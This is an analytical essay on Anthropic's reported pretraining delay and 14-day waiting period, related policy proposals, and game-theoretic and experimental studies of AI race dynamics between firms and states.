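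The timetable for new hardware supports the same conclusion, since some of Anthropic's SpaceXAI capacity was not due until December. If the next run needed that capacity, a November start would have made it slower or smaller, and Anthropic lost nothing from part of the delay. This is only an inference, since Anthropic has not published which machines the run will use.

However, inventing a delay would have put Anthropic at legal risk, because its prospectus, filed on 26 October, already disclosed that it had chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights. For this reason techtrenches.dev, otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that there was some change to the schedule. Anthropic probably did postpone the run and found other uses for most of the hardware. It would then have lost some weeks of progress on one model, plus any value the planned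 run had over the substitute work.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

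Anthropic postponed the run because of evidence that AI is speeding up its work. METR, which examined the company from August to October, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check these estimates.

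Researchers can still use the previous model during the 14-day wait, so they lose less than 14 days of progress. If the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of W days sets the work back by W(1 − 1/g) days. For a 14-day wait, the loss is 2.8 days when g is 1.25 and seven days when g is 2, and it approaches 14 days as g becomes very large. The wait therefore slows research most when the new model would speed it up most, as a control on AI-driven acceleration should.

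On METR's central estimate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added speed and other causes for 0.2, so AI has raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate. Even if one new model accounted for all of that increase, g would be about 1.7 and the time lost to the wait would be a little under six days. The rule is therefore mild at present, and it may be useful mainly as practice.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the effects of Anthropic's measures. He estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this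 estimate is slightly too low. The wait has the larger effect because it applies to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once and research continues during it.

Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial refers to Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, while Lifland's estimate concerns the date at which AI becomes dangerous. The two are compatible, because a delay can set one company back significantly and barely change that date. If Lifland's estimate is even roughly right, the time gained is a minor benefit, and the case for the delay depends on whether Anthropic's security and alignment work makes the next model safer.

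Nobody outside Anthropic can yet confirm that it keeps to the 14 days. The company also decides which projects count as safety work or capability work, and much research is both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but techtrenches.dev objects that he does not commit anyone to checking the wait or publishing a record of it.

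### The stock market, Google and the lead

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at $2 trillion during the first day and about $1.3 trillion afterwards. By 25 November, the share price had dropped to $73.85, below the offering price.

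Shareholders are a new source of pressure. In its prospectus, Anthropic called a continuous, overlapping release schedule essential to staying at the frontier, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. An investor who read both statements could reasonably want the company to keep any delay short.

The timing limits how much the listing can explain Anthropic's decision to delay. Anthropic had chosen the delay by 26 October, more than three weeks before it had public shareholders, and it told them about the delay before they bought shares. It first made the decision with a listing in prospect, when a hidden problem with a model could have been very costly, and repeated it once listed. Deciding whether to extend the delay after a bad quarter would be a harder test.

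The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, after the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the essay's effect on the price is unclear. Some critics see the whole campaign as marketing, and techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches or fundraising. A company with so many launches will nearly always have one nearby, so the timing is weak evidence of intent. Even so, if buyers and investors value a reputation for caution, a delay can bring in some of the money it appears to lose.

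Anthropic also faced more ordinary pressure from Google, which released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a widely watched index of coding ability, and coding is a very important market for Anthropic. Anthropic had already decided on the delay when Neon came out, so Neon cannot have influenced that decision. But by 30 November, Anthropic knew about Neon and still confirmed the delay publicly, which made the delay more embarrassing to reverse.

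Amodei estimates the lead at a few months at home and six to twelve months over Chinese developers, and others have offered their own assessments. Six weeks would more than use up the lead that CA23 expects Anthropic to have. Freedom Bunker notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. RogerDearnaley, however, thinks Chinese developers have started to fall behind because American companies have made their models harder to copy. A score on a single index is weak evidence about the underlying technology, and Anthropic may know more about its own unreleased models than any of these observers.

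Amodei has made a similar claim about an earlier delay. In October he wrote on X that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company still remained among the leaders. Either it recovered quickly or the delay set it back less than Amodei thinks, and both possibilities make it easier to wait again.

### Why January is a review date

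Anthropic may begin pretraining in January at the earliest, but it has not promised to. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that the company "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with its progress by then.

Once a date is promised, engineers reserve machines for it, managers plan later releases around it, and anyone who finds a problem in the last week has to argue for breaking a commitment. With a review date instead, those who want to begin training should have to show that the security work is finished. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4o by setting the launch date first.

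But a review date can become a start date without any announcement. By January, the hardware will probably be ready, Google may have released another model, and the team will have spent weeks preparing. Anthropic has not published the standard it will apply, so it could read the evidence favourably and decide that almost any progress is satisfactory.

Anthropic could set a firm test for some of the work. For example, it could state that it will not start training until an outside team has spent a month trying to steal dummy weights from the new cluster and failed. Alignment has no such simple test, because nobody can measure the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic can only examine the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks and its latest existing models. METR and the other evaluators working inside the company might see enough to judge whether its reasoning is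 sound, but the decision is still Anthropic's. On 3 December, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) still described the delay as Amodei had, with an extension possible.

### A waiting period in law

Anthropic wants the government to require much longer waits from all frontier developers. Amodei proposes that developers should not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. This is one of five principles he outlines for federal legislation. The others are risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, and a general power to slow development when safety falls behind.

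A law requiring every American frontier company to pause would address the main objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States, because none of them would lose ground to another. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His point also applies to Anthropic's 14-day experiment.

The lead over China would still shrink. Lifland estimates that making every improvement wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead, or a little under half of a twelve-month one. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions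 and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter export controls on chips.

Lifland starts from the same figures but wants to go much further. He thinks developers need many years to learn how to control AI far more capable than people, and no American lead is that long. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every country. Amodei's answer would clarify whether he objects only to pausing alone or thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risk.

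The rule's wording would also matter a great deal, because a threshold of "significantly greater capabilities" could let a developer avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps. Lifland assumes in his estimate that the rule covers each step, and he calls that assumption generous.

According to Johnson, Amodei considers two ways the government could use a general power to slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of models that lack safeguards to match their abilities. Amodei prefers the second because it lets a company go faster by making its models safer. Lifland prefers the first because, he argues, the science of risk assessment is still so poor that decisions to block a model will always involve contested judgments. A limit on computing power is cruder, but inspectors can check it by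 counting chips, without having to decide whether a model is honest.

The political climate may favour some kind of bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and the Democrats won a majority in November's elections. But only weeks before the essay, Anthropic was promoting a weaker draft bill in Congress, as Politico reported on 16 October. According to techtrenches.dev's summary, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state laws on matters such as incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei now wants federal law to leave states free to go further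 in most areas. Until his five principles are written into a bill, it is hard to know which version the company would fight for.

### Whether such rules would protect incumbents

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how fast one model can lead to the next. OpenAI did not give a number for Altman's limit, set a timetable or name a body to enforce it.

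Two market leaders asked for rules on the same day, and critics suspected them of trying to keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that the incumbents would write rules suited to laboratories that can afford large legal teams, and then use them to shut out competitors. Mark Zuckerberg had responded to the September essay by telling the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel.

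The charge has some merit because much of the cost of regulation is fixed. If testing, audits and evaluators cost a company $50 million a year, that is about 0.06% of what Anthropic raised in November but 5% of the funds of a laboratory with $1 billion. But the proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A small developer would face these costs only as it neared the frontier, when it would already be spending very large sums on chips.

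The waiting period could work against the leaders if "significantly greater" means greater than anything already in use across the industry. A company that is catching up would then not have to wait, and the gap would narrow. If the phrase instead means greater than the company's own previous model, everyone would wait and the leaders would keep their positions. Some critics say Amodei wants to lock in Anthropic's advantage, and one widely shared post claimed that he wanted competitors held back until Anthropic could catch up.

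Le Pogam's other complaint is harder to answer. He says Amodei has much to say about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The June order that took Fable 5 offline gave few reasons. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but he has not described how it would work. Lifland also expects problems with giving officials this power, but he still supports it because a company that decides alone weighs its own profits against risks that fall mostly on other people.

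## A model of two firms that can race or wait

Anthropic's case against pausing alone depends on what its rivals would do. Soon after Amodei's call for pacing, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University studied that question in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them.

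### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability, A, is its speed added up over time, so a year of racing adds 1. A paused firm keeps the capability it has built.

The safety level, X, is measured on the same scale and stands for the capability that researchers and institutions can handle without danger. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm that races will therefore get ahead of the safety level. A firm is pacing if it moves along the safety level at speed g.

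Risk depends only on the more capable firm. A disaster can happen only while that firm is above X. It happens at a rate called the hazard, which may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its own progress raises profit at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

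### Better for both firms, but not always stable

This example uses the illustrative values α = 0.30, β = 0.20, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, all per year, and assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above safety.

If two tied firms pace, their profits grow by g(α − β), or 5% a year, with no risk. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times the current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but could end at any time, so racing is worth 1/(0.05 + h) times the current yearly profit, where h is the yearly hazard. Pacing and racing are worth the same when h is 5%. Above that, both firms would be better off pacing.

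But neither firm can choose joint pacing, because each controls only its own speed. If a firm's rival will race from a tie regardless, the rival will push the frontier past safety, and the firm would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the risk. A hazard above 5% is therefore not enough to stop a race.

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. To see when racing by both firms stops being an equilibrium, consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. For a while, the leader controls the frontier. If it slows from 1 to g, it escapes the hazard but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, which is 15% a year here. The rival does the same damage whether or not the leader slows, so β doesn't affect the choice. The leader gains by slowing only if the hazard is above 15% a year. When both firms slow together, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), or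 5% a year, because each also benefits from its rival's slowing.

These are the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium.

| Yearly hazard above safety | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Chance of disaster in 10 years of racing | Equilibrium |
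|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | 18% | racing only |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | 45% | either |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | 63% | either |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | 86% | pacing only |

In the middle range the firms have a coordination problem, because what each does depends on what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of the AI race as such a dilemma, and this model supports the objection as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. At a 2% hazard the firms have no dilemma either, since both prefer to race. Other people might object to the resulting 18% chance of disaster over ten years, but the firms do not count those people's losses.

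Pacing also requires the leading firm to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader that slows down lets its rival race until the two are level, and then they pace together. In a numerical example they give, the leader is slightly ahead and the rival will race whatever the leader does. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, even though slowing would reduce its payoff by only 1.5%.

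Pacing is not always the most profitable way to cooperate, either. When strategies can depend on the whole history of play, both firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development, with one holding back while the other pushes ahead, though this kind of cooperation could still put everyone in danger. The example meets the paper's conditions for turn-taking to be more profitable at any hazard from 5% to just under 15%.

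### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%, because racing then has a smaller growth advantage over pacing. A higher hazard also favours pacing.

If rivalry (β) rises from 0.20 to 0.28, the lower cutoff falls to 1% and the upper one stays at 15%. Fiercer rivalry makes joint racing less profitable, since each firm's gains largely cancel the other's, but it gives a leader no more reason to slow down alone. It therefore widens the range of hazards at which the firms could pace but may end up racing.

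Patience matters only if the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety. A firm with a lower discount rate then gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years, so it has more reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh convert a growing hazard into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. In the example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about two-thirds of a percentage point with each year of joint racing is equivalent to a constant 5%. When the hazard grows steadily like this, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

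The firms' choice also depends on where they start. If capability is already above safety, they have to pause before they can pace, and they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. In the example with a 10% hazard, two tied firms pause if safety needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up, and race if it needs longer. At a 6% hazard, the limit is about 11 months. Firms that are too far past safety therefore race, even though they are in the most danger.

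### Progress that a rival cannot see

The model so far assumes that each firm can see the other's capability. In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between reaching a capability and deploying it. A rival learns of the progress only at deployment, which is also when profit and risk begin.

A firm can use the lag to break a slowdown in secret. If it races while its rival is still pacing, it has a lead of (1 − g)L by the time the rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if both firms then race forever. With a one-year lag in the example, the lead equals half a year of racing and makes the firm's profit about 10% higher than a tied firm's.

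With a 6% hazard, a firm gains by cheating if the lag is longer than about a year. Under a two-year lag, cheating is worth 10.9 and continued pacing is worth 10, but once both firms expect cheating, they race and get 9.1 each. Secrecy has turned the coordination problem into something very like a prisoner's dilemma. At a 10% hazard, a firm would have to hide its progress for nearly six years to gain by cheating, and at 15% or more it never gains. But once there is a lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium at any hazard, because a firm that starts level with a rival that always races cannot make the world safer by slowing.

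Lags at AI companies usually last months. In the example, a three-month lag raises the lowest hazard at which pacing is stable from 5% to only about 5.25%. But the lead depends on how much progress a firm makes during the lag. If development ran ten times as fast, a firm could build ten times the lead in the same three months.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied slow detection when stopping is permanent. In their model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm may also distrust its rival, suspecting that it is a type that will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium in the version they analyse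 leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because it makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first.

Outside evaluators could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about the pace of progress. But a confidential assessment shortens the lag only if rivals learn enough from it to respond. An evaluator would need permission to tell rivals that a company had broken a slowdown, even if it couldn't reveal how.

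The assumption that undeployed models create no risk is hard to accept after the Hugging Face breach. If internal work is dangerous, secret racing exposes the cheating firm to disaster sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. It also puts other people at risk before anyone outside the firm knows about it.

### Races that somebody wins

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete for a lead that a rival can later close. In other models, the first to arrive wins a lasting prize, and this first-mover advantage can justify much more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an extreme case in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions.

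The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, the enmity, measures how much it minds losing. Each team chooses its own s once, and the teams choose simultaneously.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a similar rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins. Each of the n teams wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). With two teams and µ = e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half. The formulas for the other cases give the following chances of disaster, all with µ = 1.

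| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 75% |

Knowledge makes this race more dangerous because the teams can tell when cutting safety will be decisive. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% chance of disaster.

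This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that openness helps, but firms learn different things in the two models. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, so nobody can respond to what another team does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other's conduct and can respond to it. A company that publishes its benchmark scores may encourage a race, while one that lets others verify its speed may help prevent one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that revealing rivals' capabilities can increase or reduce the danger. In their model, races were usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improved the chance of winning.

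### Waiting in order to learn

Teams in Armstrong's model gain nothing by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two rival states can learn more about a technology before they use it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

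Each side's payoff is -1 if there is a disaster, -e if it loses, where e is less than 1, and 0 if it wins. The model has no discount rate, so a state with no rival would lose nothing by waiting for level 3. Waiting is risky because the other side might win or cause a disaster first. The share of value that survives a delay therefore depends on how the rival behaves, whereas it was fixed in the earlier calculation for a single developer.

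Stafford and colleagues found that a state can be most reckless when it is behind. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working, it will gamble. Catching up can make it more careful, since it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. But if a state is so far behind that a gamble would probably fail, it has little reason to try, and catching up then raises the danger.

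Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with e = 0.3, a state has some chance of causing a disaster each time it uses the most powerful version available. If that chance is above about 20%, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys, and if they draw level they use the more cautious version. If it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version. Cutting the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk. Fudenberg and Koh conclude instead that faster safety progress favours pacing, partly because in their model safety raises the level of capability that carries no risk. Research that makes a dangerous release only somewhat less dangerous may raise the total risk, as in Stafford and colleagues' example.

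### What a scarce slot would change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a paused firm can resume at any time, so it never misses a chance. *Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that a firm that stops can never start again. A company that gives up its place on a computing cluster is between these two cases, because it can resume, but only when the next slot comes free.

The following calculation goes beyond both papers. Two firms are tied with each other and level with safety, and each has a slot now for a large training run. A firm that skips its slot stands still until its next one. If both skip, safety moves ahead of them. They can later race up to it without risk, and then they pace. If either firm uses its slot, it keeps racing, and the other joins the race at its next opportunity. The other numbers come from the earlier example, with a 10% hazard.

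| Wait for the next slot | Both skip | A firm uses its slot, rival skips | Both use their slots | A firm skips, rival uses its slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 years | 9.7 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

With a wait of two months or a year, a firm that expects its rival to skip should skip too. With a three-year wait, it should use the slot whatever the rival does, and both firms end up with 6.7 instead of 9.7. The change comes at a wait of a little over two years, or just under six months if the hazard is 6%.

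The long wait matters because a firm that skips cannot respond if its rival goes ahead. It may see the rival racing and still have no chips to race with, so openness doesn't help as it does with a hidden lag. The lost time itself matters little. Two firms that both wait three years lose only about 3% of the value of pacing, because they can make up ground safely afterwards. As the wait lengthens, the fear of being left behind grows along with the temptation to go ahead. With a two-month wait, a firm that skips while its rival goes ahead ends up about 5% worse off than if both had raced, and with a three-year wait it ends up about half as well off.

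If this reasoning is right, a company could make restraint safer by securing the right to resume at short notice, for instance through a contract that keeps the cluster available while other work runs on it. Restraint would be harder if the slot that one company gives up goes straight to its rival. But the calculation ignores the possibility that the next slot may be better than the present one. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, computing capacity doubles every six months, so a laboratory that slows down has more capacity when it reaches each later stage. Halving the share of computing that goes to capability research therefore stretches an 18-month period of rapid progress only to about 22 months.

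### Two firms, a known risk and a shared disaster

With more than two firms, one firm's restraint achieves less. Gan's model has three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The contest for the prize accounts for an average of 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule in this case, and 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

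*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed. With enough firms, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off, since each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful than Gan about what a single firm can do. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can commit credibly to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A commitment is less credible if the company can revise it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so rivals have less reason to respond.

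In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that one firm in the example puts it at 3% and the other at 10%. The first thinks joint racing is worth 12.5 and pacing only 10, so it races. The second thinks racing is very dangerous, but if it understands what the first believes, it expects a race and has no reason to slow down when the two are tied. Pacing can last only if the less worried firm is worried enough. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help as much as a greater sense of responsibility, if both firms believe the evidence.

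The speed of safety progress is also fixed in the model. If a slowdown lets a company move engineers to safety work, as Anthropic did in the autumn, g rises during the pause and restraint becomes easier to sustain. The model leaves out that benefit and the chance that everyone will learn something from a minor accident before a major one happens.

Finally, in the model a disaster ruins both firms, and this is their only reason to be careful. It would be a strong reason if AI destroyed the whole industry, but many serious harms would fall mainly on other people and leave the developers in business. If only one disaster in four would end the firms' profits, they would treat a true hazard of 16% as if it were 4%. In the example, that moves them from the range where only pacing is stable to the range where only racing is stable, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

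## An experiment on falling behind in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people played a race game for money, rather than modelling what firms would do if they calculated their interests correctly. They had planned to test whether players take fewer risks when the danger is greater and whether people who like gambling take more, but neither prediction held. The result in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis of the same games, and the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests.

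### How the game worked

Strangers played online in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 experimental currency unit (ECU), worth 2 pence, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 ECUs, or £2, and tied players split the prize.

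Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's private risk of a setback, which would make the winner lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the proportion of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance of losing everything. Tied players also faced this risk, but a player who lost the race did not.

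The table gives the average earnings in ECUs for players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a 10% maximum, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. With the higher maximums, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival's choice, much like the firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

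Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, that choice carries only a 10% risk and earns about 99 ECUs on average, compared with 59 for a tie. Choosing Unsafe once was therefore tempting even when always choosing it was ruinous.

### Why the game had no deadline

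Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The average length was nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly said ten. After any round from the fifth onwards, players could expect four more on average.

The expected number of rounds left therefore never fell, so a player who started taking more risks in round 8 could not have been reacting to an approaching deadline. The players' positions and their rivals' choices did change from round to round, so the game can test how people respond to those changes, but not what they would do with one round left.

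The open end may also have encouraged players to copy each other. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of six were asked to pay 120 units into a common fund. If a group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing the money they had kept. When the players knew that the game would last ten rounds, their payments did not depend significantly on what the others had just paid. When the end was uncertain, members of successful groups paid more after the others had paid more. The experiment had only 41 groups, and paying into a fund is different from racing, but companies with a fixed launch date might still respond less to each other than the players in the AI race did.

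### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time. The main regressions use 2,888 choices that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onward. Participants were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In both groups, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

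The other registered question was whether a person's general taste for risk predicted Unsafe play. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 ECUs to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict Unsafe play. In a 95% interval calculated from one of the paper's estimates, the odds of an Unsafe choice range from 30% lower to 26% higher for people who picked the riskiest gamble than for those who picked the safest. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

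The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the lower risk.

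### Copying a rival

The exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race. This means their odds of choosing Unsafe (the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it) were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

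The effect is smaller in the kind of regression the researchers had planned to use, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient there is 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and would raise a 50% chance to only 57%. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

Some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout the game, and the planned regression attributes that shared tendency to the pair. But the players were strangers matched by software, so part of the tendency may have developed as they reacted to each other in early rounds. If so, the smaller figure could understate the rival's influence. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these figures isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far. Players probably responded to their rivals, but how strongly is uncertain.

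### Being ahead or behind

The evidence on race position is weaker. In simpler regressions, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers then let the effect of position vary with both players' choices in the previous round. When both had chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often in the next round. This difference was barely significant when the regression included the player's first choice of the game (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113).

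Adding up the coefficients of the fuller regression gives the effect of each extra step of lead in all four situations.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Only the first row has a reported significance test, so the others are rough evidence. Still, they count against a general claim that falling behind drives Unsafe choices, because players who had just chosen Unsafe seem to have been more likely to repeat it when they were ahead.

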